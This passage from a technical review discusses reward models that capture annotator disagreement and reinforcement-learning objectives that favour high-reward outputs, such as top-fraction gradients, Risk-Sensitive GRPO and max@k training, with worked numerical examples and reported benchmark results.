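If two scores each have a standard deviation of 2, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 when the scores are independent, but only 2 when their correlation ρ is 0.5. During training, the researchers estimated ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

They also trained a five-class model, which predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It is the closest equivalent of the photograph model. Both new models learn by minimizing the KL divergence between the annotators' answers and the predictions.

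The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators' choices and how well it detected strong disagreement between annotators. The disagreement score is the chance that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref disagreement score | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 disagreement score |
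|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Distributional Preference Learning loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-class model | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new models detected some disagreement without losing much accuracy, but even the best score was modest. Each test set had only 500 pairs, and about 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs were strongly divisive, so chance could easily move a score by 0.04.

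The earlier loss did badly at predicting which response people preferred, but it reached 68.4% accuracy on helpfulness in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own test, so it can work on other data. Zhang and colleagues' version ignored ties and the strength of preferences, both of which their new model uses. That extra information may make the spread easier to learn.

The five-class model's measure of disagreement, which multiplies the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s, would also miss some works that matter here. If 30% of readers give a story a 5 and everyone else gives it a 3, the result is zero, even though the story has a devoted minority.

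Zhang and colleagues used this measure to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark. Of the top 50, 21 involved disputes over whether to refuse a request, and eight involved unclear requests. A policy rewarded for this kind of disagreement might learn to be controversial without delighting anyone.

### Predicting shares from single labels

Developers may be able to train a model to predict how people will divide over a pair of responses with only one label per pair. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to estimate what share of a population would prefer one response to another. They compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. One method trained the model to match the observed shares for 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The other used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each.

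In reinforcement learning, the model gives a probability p that response B will win, and y is 1 if B wins and 0 if it loses. The reward is

1 − (p − y)².

If 70% of people prefer B, answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while answering 1 earns 0.70. The model does best by giving the true share, even though each label records a single choice.

For the Gemma-2-9B model, the single-label method had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the ten-label method. Having more prompts seems to have helped more than having more labels per prompt. Still, an error of 0.076 means predictions were typically off by about 28 percentage points. Random variation in the ten votes used to measure each share can account for at most a third of that squared error.

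Training with a logarithmic reward gave a higher error, 0.093. Li and colleagues suggest that this reward made training less stable because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, supplied the about 110,000 labels behind these shares while playing randomly chosen characters. The researchers also tested their models on 1,000 comparisons judged by three human experts, and the single-label version of Gemma-2-9B agreed with the majority 73% of the time. But they used only the majority vote, so the test doesn't show whether the predicted shares match human disagreement.

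### Rewarding a whole set of predictions

A language model can also represent a distribution by answering the same question many times. This works badly if training rewards each answer separately for a small squared error. For story B, that reward pushes every answer toward the mean of 6.5, a rating that no reader gave.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, score a set of K answers together. If the answers are p₁ to p_K and the target is y, the score is

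−(1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − y| + (1/(2K²)) Σₖ Σⱼ |pₖ − pⱼ|.

The score for a set of answers has two parts. The first rewards answers for being close to the target, and the second rewards them for differing from one another. The score is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score, so it is highest on average when the answers have the same distribution as the targets. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the set's score would fall without it.

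Suppose the target is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error penalizes the 8 most. Under the new reward, the 3 earns 0.11 and the 4 and the 8 each earn 0.36. The 8 earns as much as the 4 because it is the only answer above the target. If a developer used different readers' ratings of story B as targets, the model should in principle learn to answer 10 about 30% of the time and 5 otherwise.

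Park and colleagues' models predicted values from synthetic data, the speed and memory use of computer code, and the properties of molecules, but not human ratings. They checked how often the true value fell within ranges meant to contain it 90% of the time. After the same statistical correction for every method, the actual rate differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. The rank correlation for code speed was also higher with the new reward, at 0.66 compared with 0.61 for fine-tuning.

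In the paper, more conventional models with a separate output layer and either a pinball or a bell-curve loss did worse than the squared-error reward. On code speed, their rank correlations were 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.60. But a separate output layer trained with squared error reached only 0.23, so the weakness may come from the output layer, and the distributional losses may have helped.

### Language models as simulated readers

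A developer who can't recruit enough readers might ask language models to imitate them. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well 45 models predict how groups of people answer multiple-choice questions, using 20 datasets on subjects from moral dilemmas to jokes. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than giving every answer the same probability scores 0. If people split 70–30, a prediction of 60–40 has half the error of a 50–50 guess and scores about 50.

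The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. It dates from early 2025, and larger models tended to do better, so current models may have improved considerably. Results were much worse on Jester, a dataset of joke ratings, where even the strongest models often did worse than assigning equal probability to every rating. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training may stop models from imitating unusual or unacceptable views. This explanation seems more plausible for conspiracy beliefs, which models also predicted poorly, than for most jokes.

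Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests. Across 13 pairs of models, it improved predictions by up to 40 points when people mostly agreed, but made them worse when people's answers were spread most evenly. An untuned model may therefore be better at simulating ratings of the most divisive works. Asking models to reason for longer didn't help much, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly to 39.5.

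Using several models doesn't guarantee a varied panel. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences people highlighted in 120 web documents with those that 18 language models ranked as most important. For a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader's or model's set contained 14 sentences. Two readers shared about four of them, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about nine.

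Some of this overlap comes from the position and length of sentences. After subtracting that part, two readers agreed on 4.0% of their selections. The median for pairs of models was 9.3%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 reached 20.3%.

The comparison was uneven because each model's set contained its top choices, while each reader's set was a random sample of that person's highlights. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe sampled the two leading models' choices in the same way, the models' agreement fell to 12.2%, which halved the gap with readers. The models also had instructions, whereas people highlighted passages for their own reasons. The study can't show how much of the remaining gap this difference explains.

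The best models agreed with individual readers about as well as another reader did. They could be useful for predicting one person's choices but still make a poor panel, because they resemble one another too closely. If the same is true of ratings, a panel of models would show too little disagreement, and its upper quantile would be too close to its mean. But the study measured highlighting, and people may highlight a sentence for reasons other than liking it.

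### Predicting one person at a time

Another approach is to predict each person's rating directly. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, each rated by 15 people. Its model predicts a person's rating from the image, the prompt, personal details such as age and experience with art, and a learned profile of the person's taste. For someone new, it estimates this profile from a small set of their ratings by finding earlier users with similar preferences.

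For people who weren't in the training data, the new model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with each person's own ratings, compared with 0.40 for HPSv3, the best general reward model tested. The new model also predicted average ratings slightly better, at 0.53 against 0.51, so some of its advantage may come from better predictions of general appeal. In a separate user study, people preferred images optimized for them to images optimized for others.

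A developer could predict hundreds of people's ratings and combine them into a distribution. This would preserve the information the ROSA objective needs about who likes what. However, the distribution would probably be too narrow. The model trains on squared error, so each prediction is an average of the ratings a person might plausibly give, and averages vary less than individual ratings. If the predictions explained a quarter of the variation in readers' ratings of a story, their standard deviation would be half that of the real ratings. The developer would have to add the missing variation back before calculating an upper quantile.

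### How to test the upper tail

None of these experiments separately tested predictions of an upper quantile, an upper-tail mean or a delight probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, and Dorka reported quantiles from 5% to 25% for the trained policies. Park and colleagues' 90% ranges depend on both tails, so an error at the top could cancel an error at the bottom. Success on any of these tests doesn't show that a model can identify works with enthusiastic readers.

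Data with many raters per work would allow a more direct test. A developer could predict each work's 90% quantile, then calculate the pinball loss using ratings from new readers. The predictions should at least beat a baseline that adds the same number of points to every work's predicted mean. If they don't, the model has learned nothing useful about which works have unusually keen admirers.

Stories A and B have mean ratings of 7 and 6.5, and 90% quantiles of 7 and 10. Adding the best fixed bonus, 3.5 points, to the means gives predictions of 10.5 and 10 and an average loss of 0.35 per rating. Predicting the correct quantiles halves the loss to 0.175. Checking only that at least 90% of ratings fall at or below the predictions wouldn't reveal this difference, because both sets of predictions pass.

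## Experiments that train on a top fraction or weight high rewards more

Even a perfect reward model only scores each story, so the developer still has to decide how the policy should learn from those scores. The policy can learn from only the best stories, or from all of them while giving extra weight to those with high scores.

Researchers have tested both methods mainly on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. No human readers rated the outputs, so the rewards vary across outputs rather than across readers. The results show how well each method finds rare, high-scoring outputs, but they aren't evidence about taste.

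### Learning from the top fifth

Petersen and colleagues designed their objective for searches in which only the best result counts. It is the average reward of the policy's top outputs:

J = E[R | R ≥ q], where q is the (1 − ε) quantile of the policy's rewards.

With ε = 0.2, J is the average reward of the top fifth. If p(r) is the probability density of the rewards, then J = (1/ε) ∫ r · p(r) dr, for r above q. Training changes both the density and the threshold, so the gradient has two parts:

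∇J = (1/ε) [∫ r · ∇p(r) dr − q · p(q) · ∇q].

The share of outputs above q is always ε, so its gradient is zero. This gives ∫ ∇p(r) dr = p(q) · ∇q, again for r above q. Substituting this into the first equation removes ∇q, which would be hard to estimate, and leaves

∇J = E[(R − q) · ∇ log π(y|x) | R ≥ q].

Suppose a policy writes ten stories for one prompt, with rewards of 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The 80% quantile is 6. Each story above it gets a weight of (R − 6) / (0.2 × 10), so the 9 gets 1.5 and the 8 gets 1.0. The 6 is at the threshold and gets zero, and the other seven stories have no direct effect. An ordinary update with the average of 4.5 as its baseline would weight all ten stories by (R − 4.5) / 10, from +0.45 for the 9 to −0.35 for the 1.

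The baseline matters more when training on a top fraction than in ordinary training. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ordinary gradient unchanged on average, because ∇ log π averages to zero over all outputs. It doesn't average to zero over the top outputs alone, so the baseline has to be q, the reward at the cutoff. *A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) trains on the top 5% of formulas, but its printed update subtracts the average reward of the selected samples. If the selected samples were the best two of ten stories, with rewards of 9 and 8, that baseline would be 8.5, and the update would make the second-best story less likely.

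A policy can maximize J without always writing its best story. Once a fifth of its outputs are as good as possible, the other four fifths no longer affect J, so they can be varied but also bad.

Whether the method favors stories that a minority of readers love depends on what counts as one reward. Suppose a policy writes stories A and B equally often. Every reader rates A 7, while 30% of readers rate B 10 and the rest rate it 5. If the reward is the mean rating, A always earns 7 and B always earns 6.5, so the top fifth is all A and the method doesn't favor B. If the reward is instead the rating of one randomly chosen reader per copy, 15% of rewards are 10s, 50% are 7s and 35% are 5s. The threshold for the top fifth is then 7, and the only copies above it are copies of B rated 10, so the same algorithm favors B. The experiments below didn't test single-reader rewards.

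### A search for formulas

To test this objective, Petersen and colleagues trained a small neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. Each formula's reward depended on how well it fitted a set of data points. They ran each method 100 times on each of 12 standard test formulas, with 2 million candidate formulas per run. A run succeeded only if it found the exact test formula or an algebraic equivalent.

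The risk-seeking gradient found the target formula in 83.6% of runs, and the ordinary gradient found it in 46.7%. Petersen and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method, so the comparison seems fair. The gap was largest for x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, which the risk-seeking method found in every run and the ordinary one in 1%. Both methods always found three other formulas and never found the hardest one.

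A simpler method, which raised the probability of the ten best formulas found so far, succeeded in 75.2% of runs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from focusing on good examples in any reasonable way.

The experiments also showed a drawback of ignoring the average. When the target was √x, the risk-seeking policy ended with a higher average reward among its top 5% of formulas but a lower average over all of them. The lower overall average doesn't matter in a search that keeps one formula, but it would matter to a reader who receives one random story.

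### Risk-Sensitive GRPO

Many developers train language models on mathematics with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. In September 2025, Jiang and colleagues proposed Risk-Sensitive GRPO, which maximizes the exponential utility of the rewards across a policy's answers. As before, β sets how much extra weight high rewards get.

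If a group has N answers with rewards r₁ to r_N, answer i gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (1/β) · [exp(βrᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)) − 1].

The advantage replaces the difference between the reward and the group average, and the rest of the training algorithm stays the same. As β approaches zero, the advantage becomes that difference. As β grows, the highest reward in the group gets nearly all the weight.

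The table shows how strongly each method would push the ten stories in the earlier example, after dividing by the number of samples.

| Reward | Ordinary | Top fifth | Exponential, β = 0.25 | Exponential, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.45 | +1.50 | +0.61 | +0.59 |
| 8 | +0.35 | +1.00 | +0.39 | +0.15 |
| 6 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| 5 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| 4 (two stories, each) | −0.05 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
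| 3 (two stories, each) | −0.15 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Exponential weighting uses every sample, but at β = 1 it hardly distinguishes a sample scoring 4 from one scoring 1, and it lowers the probability of a sample scoring 6, which ordinary training would raise.

In the mathematics experiments, each answer was either right (1) or wrong (0). If one answer out of 16 is right, its advantage is 0.94 under GRPO and 2.14 with β = 2. If 15 are right, the single wrong answer has an advantage of −0.94 under GRPO and −0.43 with β = 2. With β = 2, the total size of the advantages, ignoring sign, is greatest for problems that the model gets right about 27% of the time, compared with 50% under GRPO, so the model learns more from hard problems.

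*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) applies the same objective to diffusion language models and shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, exponential weighting adds β to the log odds of success. If one answer in 16 is right, the odds are 1 to 15. Setting β to 2 multiplies those odds by e², which gives the right answer 33% of the total weight. But if no answer is right, the weights don't change, so the method can't learn from a problem that the model never solves.

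### Why ordinary training can miss the best answer

Suppose a policy writes an excellent story with a reward of 1.0 in 1% of cases, a decent one with a reward of 0.6 in 90%, and a worthless one with a reward of 0 in the remaining 9%. The average reward is 0.55. The excellent story is 0.45 above average and the decent one only 0.05 above, but the policy writes the decent one 90 times as often. Over many samples, training therefore reinforces the decent story ten times as much in total.

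Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the excellent story can lose probability even though it is the best. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per story, one update with a learning rate of 1 changes the excellent story's probability by the following amounts.

| Training objective | Relative change in the excellent story's probability |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | −3.1% |
| Exponential, β = 2 | −1.2% |
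| Exponential, β = 4 | +0.3% |
| Exponential, β = 20 | +9.1% |
| Exponential, β = 40 | +4.6% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for such policies in general. An ordinary update can make the best option less likely, while an update with a large enough β always makes it more likely. Raising β past some point slows learning, though, because the best option already has almost all of the exponential weight and a larger β mainly shrinks the 1/β at the front of the formula.

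The researchers also simulated a choice among 100 options, starting with a policy that mostly chose options with rewards around 0.6, when the best reward was 1.0. Policies trained with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, and those with β of 4 or more reached 1.0. This demonstrates well how a policy can get stuck, but the researchers chose the starting point to make that happen.

### Results on mathematics problems

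The main experiments trained five language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy for three of the models with one attempt per problem and with 32. The 32-attempt measure, pass@32, is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-Sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
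| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

Risk-Sensitive GRPO improved pass@32 for all three models without much loss of single-attempt accuracy, which rose for two of them. This is better than expected from theory, since the objective sacrifices some average reward for high rewards. Learning more from hard problems probably helped the models solve new ones. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods designed for pass@k did better than Risk-Sensitive GRPO with 32 attempts but slightly worse with one.

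Risk-Sensitive GRPO didn't always preserve the original model's abilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO reduced average pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%. On MATH500, the original model reached 89.6%, GRPO 78.4% and Risk-Sensitive GRPO 83.8%, so Risk-Sensitive GRPO avoided about half of the loss. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one for training to find it.

The Risk-Sensitive GRPO paper measured diversity by sampling 1,024 solutions per problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and counting the distinct final answers. Risk-Sensitive GRPO produced more distinct answers than GRPO. The paper takes this as a sign of more diverse reasoning, but competition problems normally have one correct answer, so the extra answers are mostly wrong. The measure also misses different ways of reaching the same answer.

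About 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved in up to 40% of attempts under Risk-Sensitive GRPO, while only 3% went the other way. However, 3% went from always solved to sometimes failed, compared with 1% in the opposite direction. The model trained with Risk-Sensitive GRPO explored more but made occasional mistakes on easy problems.

### Setting targets at chosen quantiles

A developer may care about several parts of the distribution at once. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets the developer request an improvement at any quantile, for one reward or several. The method adds terms to the usual reward so that training enforces these requests as constraints.

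A standard way to enforce a quantile constraint is to add a bonus to the reward of outputs that reach the target score. Suppose the 10% quantile has to be at least 4, which means that fewer than 10% of outputs may score below 4. The developer adds a bonus λ to the reward of every output that scores 4 or more, raises λ while too many outputs fall short, and lowers it once the policy meets the target. To require a 90% quantile of at least 9, the developer would instead give the bonus to outputs that score 9 or more. Just over 10% of the policy's outputs would then need to reach that score, and the original reward would still govern the rest.

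Wang and colleagues designed the method to prevent rare but serious failures, such as harmful conversations and insecure code. In tests on conversation and code generation, it improved the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. These results suggest it could help developers improve a creative model's worst outputs. They are weaker evidence that it could improve the best ones, because rare excellent outputs may be much harder to learn from than common acceptable ones.

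### Too few samples in the top fraction

Petersen and colleagues scored 1,000 formulas for each update, learned from about 50 of them, and used the rest only to set the threshold. This is reasonable when a fast computer program does the scoring, but human readers would spend most of their time on samples the model doesn't learn from.

Small groups also cause a statistical problem. If a developer samples 16 stories per prompt, there is a 44% chance that none is in the policy's true top 5%. Training would still reinforce the best of the 16, even if it was ordinary. Pooling stories from many prompts gives a larger batch, but the top 5% might then be the stories written for the easiest prompts.

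The best samples in a small group also have a lower average, in expectation, than the true top fraction they stand for. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fifth averages 0.9, but the best two of ten samples average only 0.86. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OrderGrad*, avoid this mismatch by defining the objective for a group of fixed size. For example, they maximize the expected average of the best two out of four samples, and derive a gradient estimate that is correct on average for that quantity. Larger groups approximate a true quantile objective more closely, but in a simple numerical test they also made the gradient noisier.

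Parmas and colleagues compared this top-two objective with GRPO and with training for the single best of four on mathematics problems. With 256 attempts, the top-two objective beat GRPO by 9.2 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With one attempt, it beat the best-of-four objective by 5.7 and 1.8 points. Averaging two good samples therefore seems to give a steadier training signal than using only the best one. Averaging the top two of six samples instead of four improved results with many attempts but reduced single-attempt accuracy.

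A related experiment rewarded correctness in the top two answers and penalized length in the two longest. The model's answers became much shorter, and it stayed about as accurate as the version trained without a length penalty. When GRPO added the two rewards for every answer instead, the model performed poorly and its outputs collapsed. A developer could use the same design to reward a creative model's best drafts and penalize its worst.

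### Steadier thresholds

Another remedy for noisy thresholds is to carry them over from one batch to the next. *RiskPO* (2025) updates its estimate of the α quantile by

q ← q + γ · (α − share of the batch below q).

If α is 0.8 and 90% of a batch falls below the threshold q, q drops by 0.1γ, so a single unusual batch can't move it far. With right-or-wrong rewards, most quantiles are exactly 0 or 1, so RiskPO combines answers to different questions into "papers" and tracks each paper's total score, which can take more values.

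*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a second neural network to predict the threshold for each prompt and risk level, which accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The policy also receives the risk level as an input, so one model can be more or less cautious on request. The paper's objective is risk-averse and concerns the lowest rewards, but the same approach might work for the highest.

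*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws thresholds evenly from the range of possible rewards, rather than choosing one, and maximizes the average logarithm of the chance of exceeding them. Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of reaching a high reward from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising the chance of reaching a lower one from 40% to 80%. This gives rare successes a lot of influence, which is useful if the rewards are accurate.

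### When one sample dominates

Exponential weighting needs no threshold, but a large β can make the update depend mostly on a single output. Among the ten example stories, the one with a reward of 9 gets 25% of the total weight at β = 0.25, 69% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2.

The right β also depends on the reward scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues tested values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 and recommend 2. On a scale from 1 to 10, the range is nine times as wide, so the equivalent of their recommended value is about 0.22. Using β = 2 on that scale would be like using β = 18 in their experiments.

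In those tests, larger values of β helped the models solve more of the training problems at least once, but average training reward grew more slowly. The researchers also tried starting with a high β and lowering it, switching to ordinary training partway through, and using a larger β for harder problems. None of these gave better single-attempt accuracy than a constant β of 2.

In training, a dominant sample does the most harm when its score is wrong. The same danger applies to methods that use an imperfect reward model to choose among a fixed model's outputs, which *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyzes. The paper warns that rare, extreme scores can dominate the choice and lead to reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good.

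Petersen and colleagues tested noisy rewards by adding random errors to the rewards for one formula, and their method kept finding it even when the errors were large. But those errors were independent, so a bad formula that got too high a reward once would probably not get one again. The test doesn't cover a reward model that overrates a certain style, which would make the same error every time.

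Replacing rewards with ranks limits the influence of extreme scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an output by its quantile among the reference model's outputs, so the highest possible score is 1, however extreme the original reward was. The strength of the KL penalty determines how selective training is. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy makes only the top 23% of the reference model's outputs more likely. Ranks can't correct a reward model that puts a bad story first, but they prevent that story from counting a hundred times as much as the one in second place.

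### Loss of entropy

A policy with low entropy has little chance of discovering better outputs. The top-fraction update may reduce entropy because it makes outputs in the top group more likely, even those the policy already writes often, and never directly makes any output less likely. Jiang and colleagues saw rapid entropy collapse with a pass@k method that also never directly made outputs less likely.

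Some pushes can be negative without changing the average gradient. In the ten-story example, a developer could subtract 0.25 from every push, including the zeros. The 9 would get +1.25, the 8 would get +0.75 and the other eight stories would get −0.25 each. This baseline is allowed because the developer subtracts it for all ten stories. Parmas and colleagues use a more careful version that calculates each sample's baseline from the other samples.

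Petersen and colleagues added an entropy bonus to their objective. Their method still worked reasonably well when they removed only the bonus, only the risk-seeking gradient, or only the rules against pointless formulas. Removing more than one of these sometimes made it much worse, so the risk-seeking gradient wasn't solely responsible for the method's success.

In Risk-Sensitive GRPO, entropy was lowest with ordinary training, but it didn't rise consistently with β. Jiang and colleagues conclude that entropy is an imperfect measure of exploration. This is plausible because a model can raise its entropy by varying its wording while repeating the same idea.

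Too much entropy is also a problem. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, report that training on problems with checkable answers often swings between entropy collapse and entropy explosion. They blame the use of the group's average reward as a baseline, which unusual rewards can distort, and replace it with a quantile. With the 80% quantile, for example, the baseline is 0 on hard problems, where at least 80% of the answers are wrong, and training only reinforces the right answers. On easier problems the baseline is 1, and training only discourages the wrong answers.

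## Experiments that train on the best of several outputs

Training can also directly optimize max@k, the expected reward of the best of k independent outputs. When each output is either right or wrong, max@k becomes pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each output is right with probability p.

A larger k makes the objective favor high rewards more strongly. The objective weights the reward quantile at level u by k · u^(k−1), so the top tenth of outputs gets 10% of the weight when k is 1, 19% when k is 2, 57% when k is 8 and 81% when k is 16.

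The experiments below all concern the spread across outputs. Programs or other models scored the outputs, and no human readers took part.

### Estimating the best of k

A developer could estimate max@2 by sampling two outputs and recording the better reward, but a larger sample gives a less noisy estimate. Each group of k outputs within a sample of n is itself a random draw of k outputs, so averaging the best reward over all such groups gives an unbiased estimate of max@k.

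Four outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 form six pairs. The better reward is 1.0 in three pairs, 0.6 in two and 0.4 in one. Averaging these six values gives a max@2 estimate of about 0.77, compared with a mean reward of 0.55 for the four outputs.

Sorting the rewards from lowest to highest makes it unnecessary to list the groups. The i-th reward is the best in its group only if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 outputs below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

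Σᵢ C(i − 1, k − 1) · rᵢ / C(n, k).

In the example, the four rewards get weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If c of the n outputs are right and the rest wrong, the formula reduces to 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With two right answers out of 16, this gives a pass@4 of 45%. Putting the observed success rate of 1/8 into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ instead gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

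*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k samples. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, the probability that a single sample is correct, and n right-or-wrong results can give unbiased estimates only of polynomials up to degree n. The same fact limits what we can learn about taste from a few answers per reader.

### Hitchhiking

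Training also requires a rule for how much credit each output gets. The simplest method splits the sample into groups of k and gives every member the best reward in its group. A poor output can then gain credit from a good one in its group, a problem that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*. If the output with reward 0.2 is grouped with the one with reward 1.0, and the 0.4 with the 0.6, the worst output gets as much credit as the best and more than the second best.

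These errors cancel over many batches, but the noise slows learning. The noise gets worse as k grows, because more poor outputs then share the credit for a single good one.

RSPO, short for Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization, and Pass@K Policy Optimization both solve this by crediting an output only for what it adds. The credit for output i is

(1 / C(n, k)) Σ [best reward in the group − best reward without i], over all groups of k that include i.

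The two papers derive their formulas differently, but algebra shows that the formulas give the same credits. (ROSA uses the same idea, with many readers' reward functions instead of one.) The credits for the four outputs above are as follows:

| Reward | Ordinary training | Hitchhiking, k = 2 | Added value, k = 2 | Added value, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.03 | 0 |
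| 0.6 | +0.02 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.35 |

When rewards are right-or-wrong, the expected credit for a right answer is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times its value in ordinary training without a baseline, where k is the number of outputs and p is the model's success rate on the problem. With k = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Problems with a success rate below about 26% get more weight than in ordinary training, and easier ones get less.

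Training for a larger k also makes the policy take more risks. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that draws a number from a bell curve. The reward is the number's square if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As k increases, the best policy centers its curve closer to 1. More of its attempts exceed 1 and earn no reward, but the best of k attempts is usually better. A comedy writer who keeps only the best joke can take similar risks.

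### Gains with many attempts and losses with one

Walder and Karkhanis sampled 16 outputs per problem and trained models for several values of k. They trained the mathematics models on the MATH dataset and the coding models on short Python tasks, where the reward was the share of tests passed. They then tested the coding models on HumanEval, another set of programming problems. The results are averages over three training runs.

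| Model and task | One attempt, trained with k = 1 | One attempt, k = 8 | 16 attempts, k = 1 | 16 attempts, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Training with k = 8 cost between 1.5 and 4 percentage points with one attempt and gained between 5 and 11 points with 16.

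Training on the best of several outputs doesn't always lower single-attempt accuracy. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids, ordinary training of Gemma 2 9B stalled at 2% accuracy with one attempt. Training with k = 8 reached 27%, and accuracy with 16 attempts rose from 8% to 45%. Ordinary training solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% for k = 8. When success is this rare, finding any correct answers matters more than the exact objective.

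Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. It did better than an ordinarily trained model when both were given several attempts, and equally well when both were given one. This schedule seems promising, although Jiang and colleagues found that lowering the risk setting during Risk-Sensitive GRPO did not improve single-attempt accuracy.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested RSPO on five sets of mathematics problems, mainly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. RSPO beat the hitchhiking method on all five, and the hitchhiking method got worse as k increased. Models tended to do best when the k used in training matched the number of attempts in the test. Similar patterns appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model and on two newer problem sets that were unlikely to be in the training data. The paper didn't compare RSPO with Pass@K Policy Optimization,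 but the two methods assign identical credits, so their results would probably differ little.

### Too few samples per prompt

Setting k equal to the number of samples works poorly because the samples then form only one group of k. Walder and Karkhanis found that Gemma 2 9B solved 44.8% of mathematics problems within 16 attempts when trained with an earlier method that set both k and the number of samples to 16, and 48.4% when trained with their own method at k = 8. The earlier method did worse even though it optimized for success within 16 attempts. Zhang, Gao and colleagues held k at 4 and varied the number of samples from 4 to 32. Results were worst with 4 samples and best with 32, so they recommend sampling at least 2k outputs.

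Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that learning a nearly optimal policy for the best of k attempts takes about k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. It takes more because small probabilities matter more. If one policy has a 1% chance of writing a brilliant story in a single draft and another has a 2% chance, their chances of writing at least one in 16 drafts are about 15% and 28%. A developer therefore has to measure rare successes accurately to choose the better policy.

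For creative work, a reward model would have to do most of this scoring, because asking readers to rate dozens of stories for every prompt would be expensive.

### Learning from an older policy's samples

Developers often update a policy several times on the same batch of outputs because generating new ones is slow. After the first update, the outputs come from a slightly older version of the policy. Ordinary training corrects for this by multiplying each output's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

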